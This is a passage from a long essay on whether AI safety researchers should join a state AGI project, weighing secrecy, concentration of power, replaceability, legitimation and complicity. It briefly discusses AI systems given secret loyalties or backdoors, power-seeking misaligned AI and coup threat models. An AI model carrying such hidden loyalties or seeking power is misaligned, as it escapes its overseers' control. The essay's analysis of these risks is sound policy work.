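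He had also thought of openness too simply, with published weights at one extreme and near-total secrecy at the other. He now proposes a middle course:

- Companies would publish how capable their internal models are once those models passed certain test scores.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model that a company was still using internally.
- Companies would publish their safety cases and invite comments, and employees could criticise them in public without asking permission.

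The same few people would still make the decisions, but Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into examining the evidence. A researcher whose managers dismissed a warning could point to outsiders who had tested the same model.

Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he thinks officials would exaggerate this harm, because China would already know most of the information and a safety case doesn't help anyone race. One reader objected that other American companies and the makers of open models can't spy as well as the Soviet Union did, so published results would show them which research to pursue and help them raise money. This objection seems right about capability scores, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a safety case. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race was more dangerous when competitors knew everyone's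 capabilities.

A more cautious compromise would let in a few outside auditors. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish) proposes holding AI audits in secure reading rooms, where auditors could see sensitive material with less risk of a leak. That would give an insider somebody independent to convince, though the public would have to trust the auditors' verdict.

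Kokotajlo went further in July 2026, when his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Lawfare, the two countries in the scenario adopt "tremendous transparency" about AI research to prevent a race. If that is feasible, a state project could be open about its research, and this openness could reassure a rival.

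American policy has moved toward secrecy. The June 2026 executive order on early government access to new models uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. RUSI, a British security think tank, notes there is still no agreement on how much access independent evaluators need, and expects them to need more as models become more sophisticated.

### Why one project might ignore its critics

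Hadshar and Davidson worry about a single project's power as well as its secrecy. A merger would remove competitors, who are best placed to notice and expose malpractice. It would also strengthen the project's ties to the executive branch, because a president can work more closely with one project than with several. The project would gain the government's other resources, and the government would become less independent of it.

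Hadshar and Davidson think a single AGI project would make a coup more likely. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers, so other people soon get access to similar AI. A single project could keep its most advanced systems for itself. Its leaders could also give those systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases or backdoors that favour a small group, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect them. Hadshar and Davidson fear that such a group could seize power permanently.

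The government could build checks into the project by limiting its right to lobby or make money, requiring it to publish its risk analyses, and letting many companies sell services based on its models. But Hadshar and Davidson consider these checks weaker than competition because they are policies, which people can reverse. A company that ignores its competitors may go out of business, whereas a very powerful project might ignore an oversight board without consequences. They had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem. The project's leaders could also overrule or dissolve an internal safety team that was meant to restrain them.

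A safety researcher's findings can also have more influence when there are rival developers. In the discussion of Forethought's note, Davidson argued that one responsible developer could change everyone's behaviour, for example by producing compelling evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. The others could then no longer claim ignorance or say that safe development was impossible. A reader replied that the evidence would probably be unclear and that companies wouldn't give their competitors a valuable solution. Davidson expected the advantage of having several developers to disappear once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world, because one careless developer could then cause a catastrophe. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

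Competition can weaken internal checks too. Hadshar and Davidson admit that a chief executive in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping the checks that would reveal secret loyalties. A single project could also more easily stop to investigate a warning sign. A researcher with an alarming result might therefore do better in a single project than among several developers if the project's leaders wanted to know about it, and worse if they didn't.

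Misaligned AI is also a risk. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance that it causes a catastrophe below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance of stopping in time.

### Government compared with a company board

AI companies keep secrets too, so it would be unfair to compare a secret state project with open companies. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically told the public about a new capability three to nine months after they had it. Harris and Harris heard dozens of complaints from officials and company staff that policy teams filtered what the government learned and that technical researchers couldn't speak to officials directly. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

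Aschenbrenner thinks the state would be a safer owner of superintelligence because it has a tested chain of command. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government, and he says AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. Governments have constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have restrained the American state for centuries even though its army could have seized power. Nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's.

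Some of these restraints work because a ruler needs other people's cooperation. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help with a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president whose soldiers and analysts were mostly AI systems wouldn't need much human help either. Harris and Harris, who favour a project, say that the constitution's checks weren't designed for this much power, and that a political appointee on a four-year term might hold more power than any leader in history.

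The chain of command may also be unclear. According to Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, during 2026 the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. A safety researcher with an urgent warning would first have to find out which agency could act on it.

Harris and Harris propose some ways to make sure warnings reach the people in charge. The project's overseers would talk to technical researchers constantly instead of relying on managers, and researchers who contradicted their managers would have legal protection. A full-time expert on AI control would have some authority over development and would report directly to the project's leaders. These measures would help a researcher whose immediate boss wouldn't listen, but not one whose warning the leaders had rejected. Courts and Congress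 could still help that researcher, which is an advantage a government project has over a company, but only if a judge or a member of Congress had the clearance to hear the warning.

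## What one more safety researcher would change

Legal protection for people who raise warnings is useful only if the project employs people who would raise them. But that doesn't mean every safety-minded researcher should join, because somebody else might do the job almost as well, and joining would mean giving up other work that might be worth more.

### Who would take the post otherwise

The difference a recruit makes inside the project depends on who would otherwise have been hired, so it can be much smaller than their achievements suggest. It is close to zero if the next candidate is just as able and just as worried about catastrophe, but it could be large if that candidate would approve whatever the managers wanted.

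People often excuse taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) considers this a weak excuse. Employers usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, so in a harmful job that person would do more harm than a replacement would. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit adds to the total work done. Common-sense morality also gives people a reason not to do harm themselves, even if someone else would do it instead.

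The points about skill and scarcity apply to good work too. Safety researchers could be especially hard to replace in a state project, because any replacement would have to pass the vetting, accept the restrictions and know how to do the research.

Replacing researchers who join the project also affects other employers. If a recruit leaves Anthropic for the project, Anthropic may hire someone from a non-profit, which may then hire a new graduate. The project could therefore weaken a non-profit without recruiting from it.

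### What a few insiders could do

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues for joining even a careless developer in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a rushing company whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take misalignment seriously. Ten of its staff do take it seriously, but they have little political capital, so they need to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their precautions must require few resources and stay out of their colleagues' way. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the risk compared with having none.

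A state project in a hurry to beat China could be much like this company. But Shlegeris assumes a start-up culture in which employees can act without asking permission. Staff would have less freedom in a classified project where several people had to approve any code before it ran.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much the ten could do. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. Ten out of a thousand researchers might expect 1%, and one reader guessed 0.3%, because the company would see their work as less useful than other people's. He thought they could do useful safety work even with that much. His bigger objection was that almost every useful precaution interferes with other people's work, though he made a partial exception for checking records of how staff had used the company's AI systems. Several people also doubted that ten safety researchers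 picked at random would achieve much. Even Shlegeris's side accepted that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill, so someone excellent at research but bad at office politics may be a poor choice for this role.

The value of another recruit also depends on how many like-minded people already work there. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He thinks one more person makes much less difference to whether Anthropic adopts precautions, because many people there would try to adopt them anyway.

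A project that merged the companies might start with far more than ten worried people. In 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Signing a statement is much easier than choosing a job for the sake of safety, but the signatures suggest that concern is common among the people a project would hire.

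But officials might not choose those people. Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred, which the companies could probably fill without anyone who had signed. One reader of Shlegeris's post feared that a company would decide that people who worry about misalignment cause constant trouble, and stop hiring them. A state project could use its vetting to exclude them too. An extra safety researcher would matter most in a project that did this, but would also have the least chance of being hired there.

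### How the job could change the researcher

Recruits may become less worried about AI risk after they join. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues can change someone's mind through social influence instead of good arguments. High pay and shares that reward staying make it harder to leave. Companies have also encouraged applicants for safety roles to try out for other jobs. Even people who keep their views may be unable to do the work they came for. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, citing a lack of support.

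80,000 Hours still thinks a safety role at an AI company is the best option for some people. But it recommends avoiding most other roles there, including fundraising and communications, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It also says hoping to change the company's culture shouldn't be a main reason for joining. Those who do join should keep friends and savings outside the company, stay in touch with other people who work on AI risk, and be ready to quit.

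This advice comes from expert opinion, since nobody seems to have measured how much people's views change. It would be much harder to follow in a state project at a remote site. A researcher could keep friends outside the project but couldn't ask them whether a classified experiment was a mistake.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, took similar precautions when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had already published his main views and wanted to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He also agreed with Anthropic that he could publish freely in his own name and would need approval only for writing about his work there, terms that a classified project could hardly offer.

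### When safety work speeds up the project

Safety research can also help a project build dangerous systems sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but notes that people disagree strongly about which research does. The problem could be worse in a military project, because officials would be keener to deploy a system that reliably followed orders.

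One person's contribution to speed could matter more in a small AGI project than in the field as a whole. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased their number by only 1/6,000. One person's share of a core team of 300 would be 20 times as large, and the team's members would probably also be unusually productive.

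Speeding up the project isn't always harmful, because it could lengthen its lead. But a researcher who expects rivals to speed up too should count the added speed as a harm.

### What independent institutions would lose

Few people work on AI safety full time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. Among well-known independent organisations, METR had 31 technical staff, Apollo Research 19 and Redwood 10. If a state project hired 30 of these 60 people, the three organisations would lose half their technical staff.

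The count relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and readers thought it was too low. One noticed that the figures for earlier years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true number could be 50–100% higher. But doubling the technical count and adding a year's growth at an estimated 21% still gives a total of only about 1,500 for 2026.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employed about 90 of the 600 technical specialists. The other 500 or so worked at around 60 organisations, an average of about eight each. Large companies can usually replace someone who leaves, but a group of eight that lost its two most experienced members might have nobody left to train their replacements.

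Outside organisations can do things that insiders can't. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but publicly disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed. An employee could have made the same argument internally, but if the company had published it, readers would have wondered what else the employee had wanted to say.

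METR had also negotiated the right to say when Anthropic removed information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers couldn't see that evidence, but they knew it existed and that METR's conclusions depended on it.

Insiders can speak publicly by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did. But someone who resigns loses access to the next model, whereas an evaluator can criticise one model and come back to test another. Rebuilding an evaluator with former insiders is also hard. 80,000 Hours warns that employers who value independence may worry about an applicant's history at an AI company, particularly if the applicant still owns shares in it.

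Independent evaluators may soon need more staff. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A state project that wanted similar checks would need evaluators who had not already left to join it.

Outside researchers also help insiders directly. Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside a careless company than inside it, and wants those outside to develop methods that the ten insiders can use. Any developer can adopt a method once it is published, but classification might keep it inside the government project. The loss is therefore especially large when someone joins the project whose published work several developers already use.

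Carlsmith worries about too many safety researchers gathering at Anthropic, for reasons that would apply at least as much to a state project. The researchers might start to think alike, become less willing to criticise their employer, and leave the field too dependent on one organisation. He joined anyway because he thought the job suited him much better than the alternatives.

Safety work outside the project would lose some of its value if the project merged every American developer and refused to let evaluators in. Outside evaluators could still study older and foreign models and advise Congress, but they couldn't test the systems that mattered most. A more secretive project could therefore give an individual evaluator a stronger reason to join, even though it would be worse for the world.

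### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher at an independent evaluator is considering an alignment job on the project. One point means a one-in-a-million change in the chance of catastrophe, and all the numbers are invented.

- In the project, the researcher would lower the risk by 10 points, and the next candidate would lower it by 6.
- At the evaluator, the researcher's work lowers the risk by 5 points, and a successor's would lower it by 3.
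- By speeding up the project, the researcher would raise the risk by 3 points, and the next candidate would raise it by 2.

The net benefit of moving is (10 − 6) − (5 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 1 point. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gain inside | Loss outside | Added speed | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| The next candidate would lower the risk by 8 points | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
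| The project already has a large safety team, which halves what either candidate could add | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| The evaluator can't find a successor | 4 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| The researcher's work speeds up the project more, adding 5 points of risk | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| The project would otherwise leave the post empty | 10 | 2 | 3 | +5 |

Moving does more harm than good if the next candidate would lower the risk by more than 7 points, if losing the researcher's current work outside the project would raise it by more than 3, or if the added speed would raise it by more than 2. Nobody could estimate these numbers accurately enough to rely on the total, which also leaves out any respectability the researcher would lend the project. But before deciding, a researcher can ask who else might take the post and who could take over their current work. The answers may matter more than a better estimate of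 their own talent.

Safety work outside the project would lose almost nothing if the person joining were new to the field, or were a company employee whose old job disappeared in a merger. These people have a stronger case for joining than an experienced evaluator with the same skills.

### Whether the project needs willing staff

The example assumes that the project will go ahead whatever the researcher does. If a lack of willing researchers would stop or slow the project, refusing to join could help do that, rather than only leaving the post to the next candidate.

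Aschenbrenner thinks the state will get involved because superintelligence will determine which countries have military power. Critics reply that most technologies with military uses never led to a Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments buy these from private industry and keep secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. The state controlled an unusually large share of the work on nuclear weapons.

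The disagreement is partly about what AGI will be like. If it is like electricity, the armed forces can buy it and add their own secret data and tools. If it can carry out almost any task on command, the government has a much stronger reason to control it. Aschenbrenner's side can also point out that training the best models takes scarce chips and huge computing clusters, which a state can deny to its rivals, much as it can restrict uranium enrichment. A rival that stole the weights could skip the training, but the state could require strict security without employing the researchers.

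In an appendix to their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments that a merger is inevitable:

- Training might become too expensive for more than one project. But if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.
- The leading project might automate its research and get so far ahead that nobody could compete. The government could prevent this by making it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.
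- National security might force the government to step in. But it could do so through defence contracts and partnerships, without merging the companies.

The argument about revenue is the least reassuring, because the government could still decide to merge two profitable projects. The argument about contracts is stronger and fits what has happened so far, since state control has grown without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson still think a merger is plausible, and they agree that if one were certain, it would be better to start working towards a good version early. Researchers who join for that reason should be fairly sure that a merger is inevitable, because joining makes one more likely.

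Even if a project needs willing staff, it could start with engineers who know how to train large models and hire a safety team later, or never. If only the most worried researchers refused, the project might go ahead with nobody to do the work of Shlegeris's ten. Refusals could delay it only if many of the people who build the models also refused. The 1,386 signatures suggest that this isn't impossible, but the signers were asking the government for help, which is very different from turning down a job.

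### When AI does much of the research

Automation weakens researchers' threat to refuse. Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. But if the trend continues, a project that needs several hundred researchers today might soon manage with a few dozen.

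If a project cut its research team, the remaining staff would each have more influence. Suppose the team shrank from 300 people to 30. Each remaining member's share of the team would rise from 1/300 to 1/30, but a researcher picked at random would have only a one-in-ten chance of staying, so their expected share would still be 1/300. The project's leaders would choose who stayed, so a researcher who often objected might have worse odds. One reader of Shlegeris's post feared that a company could end up running a superintelligence project with a small trusted group and keeping it secret from most of its staff.

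People may keep the most influence over which problems to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and described choosing problems as the job of its most senior staff. But AI is getting better at research judgement too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

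AI can also do some safety research. In one project, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week, according to gentic.news. A safety researcher who mainly runs experiments may therefore be competing for the post with an AI system as well as other people. They would add more by deciding which dangers to test for and by checking results when the AI doing the research might be misaligned.

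The agents' work cost about $18,000, which many non-profits could afford. If independent researchers can use strong models, automation could help a group of eight do the work of a much larger one, and losing a member to a state project would hurt the group more. If the state keeps the best models to itself, the same group will fall further behind, and its members will have more reason to leave.

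## Whether joining lends the project legitimacy

A well-known safety researcher would bring the project their reputation as well as their skill. Even if their work did no damage, their name might make the project look safer than it was. This is legitimation, which means making a project look more acceptable to the public, officials or other recruits by taking part in it. The worry applies most to well-known researchers, because an unknown graduate has little reputation to lend.

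### What the argument needs

The argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders take the presence of respected safety researchers as a sign that the project is responsible.
2. The sign reassures officials, the public and possible recruits.
3. The project then faces less scrutiny than its conduct deserves.

Someone could test the first premise by describing the same project to two groups, mentioning its safety staff to only one, and comparing how much each group trusted it. Nobody in the debate about AI companies seems to have run such an experiment, but there is some indirect evidence about recruits. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, tells readers who worry about catastrophe that it seems much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams addressing them. That advice is sensible, but anyone who follows it is treating a safety team as a reason to join.

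The second premise needs evidence that people act differently because safety researchers have joined the project. For example, an official might drop a proposed rule and give the quality of the project's safety staff as the reason.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because some of the reassurance may be justified. Suppose officials correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A respected researcher joins and lowers it to 9%, but the officials now believe it is 5%. The project is slightly safer, but the officials underestimate the danger by four percentage points and may allow risks they would have forbidden before. If they had lowered their estimate only to 9%, their reassurance would have been justified.

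Other staff might also provide the same reassurance. One participant in online debates doubted that AI companies would suffer much if all their alignment researchers quit. Much ordinary work on making models do what users want looks like alignment research to a policymaker, and most of the people doing it wouldn't leave. A state project could likewise put engineers in a "safety division". If so, one researcher's refusal would remove little of the reassurance, unless that researcher was famous enough for people to notice.

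These doubts affect how much legitimation should count in a decision. In the hypothetical example of an evaluator considering an alignment job, moving was worth one point. The move would do more harm than good if the evaluator's reputation added more than one point of risk beyond what the next candidate's would add.

### The dispute over OpenAI jobs

So far, most arguments that safety researchers lend legitimacy to their employers have been about companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a forum post from February 2024, lists "safety-washing" among its reasons, because looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic people. The same writer had earlier complained to 80,000 Hours about its advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, warning that the companies would also use alignment work to fend off stricter rules.

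The dispute grew that July, after several safety staff left OpenAI and the public learned of its secret non-disparagement agreements. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that organisations trying to reduce AI risk should stop sending OpenAI free recruits. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there, but argued that they would need unusual skill at keeping their own judgement and dealing with the company's culture, which a public job board can't select for.

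The head of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that a listing endorsed the job, not the employer. 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI and now listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety roles. Security work was useful even at a reckless company, which still wouldn't want its models stolen. Critics answered that the intention didn't matter if readers took a listing as an endorsement of the employer. The board had long described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours later strengthened its disclaimers but kept listing the jobs.

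A job board could separate the two kinds of endorsement more clearly. One participant suggested that 80,000 Hours have one section for employers it endorsed and another for useful jobs at employers it didn't endorse. He also said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the board's readers took a listing as an endorsement. Nobody produced a survey, so the dispute about the first premise rested on people's impressions.

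Other participants tried to weigh legitimation against the work itself. One argued that everyone at OpenAI lent some legitimacy to the dangerous work elsewhere in the company, so a safety researcher had to do enough good to make up for that before they did any net good. This seems right, and it makes legitimation a harm that good work could outweigh rather than a reason for everyone to refuse to join.

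A list of recommended jobs in a state AGI project would raise the same problem. Groups have continued to recommend jobs at AI companies. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised an alignment job at OpenAI, with "Direct high impact on an important cause" among its benefits. For a government project, universities, professional societies and fellowship programmes could provide the disputed endorsement, as could the researchers who joined.

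### Harm, complicity and deception

Critics often combine three complaints that can each be true without the others: that safety researchers cause harm, that they are complicit in other people's wrongdoing, and that their presence misleads people.

- An alignment researcher whose method makes a dangerous model more useful may cause harm, even if everyone involved acted honestly and reasonably.
- An engineer who knowingly helps to plan an unjustified attack on a foreign data centre is complicit, even if the plan fails and nobody outside ever hears of it.
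- A researcher with an impressive title but no influence may do no direct damage, but still misleads people if the project presents them as proof of its caution.

Harm, false impressions and complicity call for different remedies. A researcher can reduce harm by choosing a different research topic, and can correct a false impression by speaking out. Neither ends their complicity if the rest of their work still helps somebody do wrong.

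Complicity also requires that the project do something wrong. Carlsmith suggests one possible wrong, which is imposing a risk of extinction on every living human. He writes that no private company should be in a position to do this, and that ideally no government should be either, though he is less sure that the latter is feasible. The offensive operations in Harris and Harris's plan could be another wrong. Someone who thinks the project is the safest available option may deny that it does anything wrong, and no theory of complicity can settle that disagreement.

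The philosopher Christopher Kutz sets out one of the stricter theories of complicity in his book *Complicity*. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes its central principle that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference they made themselves. Under this principle, it is no defence that another candidate would have done the same work.

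Kutz's example of Miriam resembles the case of a safety researcher. Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't separate herself from its purpose.

A safety researcher might similarly say "I only do alignment". Kutz's reply seems to apply to them too if their job is to make the next model follow orders so that the project can deploy it. It applies less clearly to an auditor who looks for reasons to stop deployment, because that job makes sense as a check on the project. But Kutz's standard for avoiding complicity is strict. He also considers an engineer complicit if they design control modules for a company whose aims they doubt and have reason to believe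 that it puts some of the modules in land mines.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on people's intentions, which they can misdescribe even to themselves. She asks instead whether the institution makes it impossible to do what a person's professional role requires. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and got a warrant to arrest Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. But he could do nothing against Hitler and Himmler, who had ordered the mass murder. Himmler even allowed one of Morgen's trials, to deter camp commandants from corruption. Morgen believed he was serving justice as a judge, but Pauer-Studer argues that no judge could do that inside the SS.

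Pauer-Studer's test is useful here, although no proposed AGI project is morally comparable to the SS. A safety role requires that evidence of danger can change what the project does. If the leaders would deploy the system whatever the safety tests found, the researcher may be doing competent technical work but can't honestly call it keeping the project safe. A recruit could ask whether a safety finding has ever delayed a training run, and who has the power to ignore such findings. Pauer-Studer doesn't conclude that every member of a bad organisation is complicit, because some members try to subvert it.

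### How much blame a safety post would carry

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. Humanitarian workers often face this problem because they may have to give supplies to a warlord to reach starving people. Lepora and Goodin's later précis of the book (2017) defines complicity as contributing, or potentially contributing, to a wrong that somebody else commits, so merely associating with a wrongdoer isn't enough. But a researcher whose reputation persuades officials not to intervene does contribute, so lending legitimacy can itself make someone complicit.

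The table applies their main tests to a safety post, assuming that the project is doing something wrong.

| Test | What it asks | A safety post in the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | How necessary is the contribution? | Usually low, but high if the leaders won't deploy a system without this person's approval |
| Proximity | How close is it to the wrong in the chain of events? | Distant for basic research, close for the final safety review |
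| Reversibility | Can the person undo it? | They can resign, but can't take back a method that the project has learned |
| Knowledge | Did they know, or could and should they have known, that they were contributing to a wrong? | They know the general danger, but perhaps not how other teams will use their work |
| Shared purpose | Do they want what the wrongdoer wants? | Little if they only want to prevent a catastrophe, more if they also want their country to win the race |

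Secrecy makes the knowledge test harder to apply. Lepora and Goodin don't blame people for not knowing what they couldn't have found out. But someone who joins a project that openly plans offensive operations can't later plead ignorance of them just because another team carried them out.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, turns the account into an equation:

Blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

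Responsibility is zero if the person had no choice, so a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. Suppose a wrong has a badness of 10. A volunteer who has full responsibility (1), contributes 0.05 and doesn't share the purpose has a blame of 0.5. A colleague who is the same except for a shared purpose of 1 has a blame of 1.5. An employee who joined through a company merger might have a responsibility of only 0.5 because leaving would be very difficult. If they contribute the same amount and don't share the purpose, their blame is 0.25. These numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate why two people doing the same job could deserve different amounts of blame.

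The position with the most power to stop a dangerous system would also carry the most blame if its holder approved one. A researcher who avoided that position to stay innocent would give up the best chance to stop such a system. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the lesser evil. They ask only that people who choose it admit they are contributing to something bad and not use their good intentions as an excuse.

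### George the chemist

A person might refuse to join even if joining would have better consequences. Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagines a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate, has poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to somebody who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

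Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, implies that George should obviously accept. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obvious. He thinks utilitarianism ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. To follow it, George would have to set aside one of his deepest convictions because of what another chemist would do. Williams connects this with integrity, which here means roughly that a person's actions fit the commitments that make them who they are.

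A utilitarian could call George's refusal self-indulgent if it leaves the world with better chemical weapons. Raemon faced a similar challenge about whether keeping good people away from OpenAI was a misguided wish for purity. The challenge is strong for anyone who thinks everyone's survival is at stake. But Williams argues that George's moral conviction is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's feelings, so he isn't saying that George should refuse in order to avoid feeling bad.

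George would do good by working less eagerly than his replacement, whereas a safety researcher would hope to do the job better than the person who would otherwise have it. The researcher's work might also express their convictions instead of violating them. Integrity may require someone committed to making AI safe to join. But for someone who believes that nobody should build superintelligence, joining would be more like taking George's job, even if they worked only on safety. This may be part of why Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, though both thought the danger was serious.

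Williams also considers whether George's choice might set a bad example, but dismisses the possibility because George's position isn't public enough. Nor is the position of a researcher who joins a secret project under a false job description. Nobody could take that choice as an endorsement, so the legitimation argument would hardly apply, but the researcher would still face George's problem in full.

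### Whether dissent can correct the impression

When Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic, he worried that people would take it as a sign that he trusts the company more than he does. He responded by stating his disagreements publicly, including his view that the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He admitted that the move does signal something, because he would have been less comfortable joining some of Anthropic's competitors.

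In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau want it to be a general expectation that researchers who join a company but would prefer a ban on AGI say so in public, and press their employer to let colleagues do the same. They would praise those who join and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join silently. One person who replied to the paper supported a global ban or pause and had often said so in conversation, but had apparently never written it down in public, so an outsider could easily have misread that silence. Another disagreed that pushing for a ban was the best plan, and a researcher with that view has less of a false impression to correct.

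Researchers who join and dissent openly would mislead the public much less, but their presence might still reassure it. An employer that tolerates its critics looks more responsible, so the public might trust it more because of them. Many people also won't read a long explanation of why someone took a job. Some people dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, so a researcher who joins one could lend it credibility while losing some of their own. A government employee might be easier to believe because they have a salary and no shares.

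A state project could stop staff from discussing their work, but it couldn't erase what they had published before they joined. A recruit could state publicly in advance how dangerous they thought the project was, what they hoped to change, and what would make them leave. That statement would gradually become less useful, because readers wouldn't know whether the recruit still believed it or whether the project had done any of the things that would make them leave.

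### What a resignation tells people

Someone who joins can later withdraw their apparent approval by resigning, which may give observers more evidence about the project than refusing to join would. Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that the project is dangerously careless. The next table shows how that estimate should change when a researcher refuses to join or resigns, given how likely each action is if the project is careless and if it is not. The numbers are invented.

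| What observers see | Probability if the project is careless | Probability if it is careful | New estimate that it is careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider refuses to join | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| An insider resigns | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| An insider stays | 40% | 80% | 33% |

An outsider's refusal to join is weak evidence that a project is careless, because many outsiders would refuse to join even a careful one. An insider's resignation is stronger evidence because they have seen more of the project. But if resigning would be a strong warning, staying must reassure people that the project is careful.

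A researcher's presence on a project can mislead people even if the researcher says nothing false. Suppose high pay, loyalty and security rules mean that only 10% of insiders would resign from a careless project and 5% from a careful one. Seeing someone stay should then lower an observer's estimate of the chance that the project is careless only from 50% to 49%. Observers who don't know how hard it is to leave might lower it to 33%. A researcher who joins planning to resign if things go wrong should therefore be honest about whether they would.

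Researchers who join can also gain influence in ways other than resigning. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. It also names former staff who became influential elsewhere, including Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours chose these successes as examples, so they don't show how often joining leads to influence.

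Outsiders might learn nothing when a researcher resigns from a classified project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues the real reason. If the public doesn't know that a researcher has joined, or can't learn why they left, that decision can't change anyone's mind outside the project.

### Leaving the posts to other people

If worried researchers refuse to join, the safety posts may go to less worried people. This reply depends on replaceability, but a worse safety team might also reassure fewer people. One critic of the job board preferred "less talented sketchy-looking people" to join AI companies, presumably because outsiders would then see the danger more clearly. That plan is risky for a state project, because officials might find the less worried staff perfectly respectable and be just as reassured while getting worse advice.

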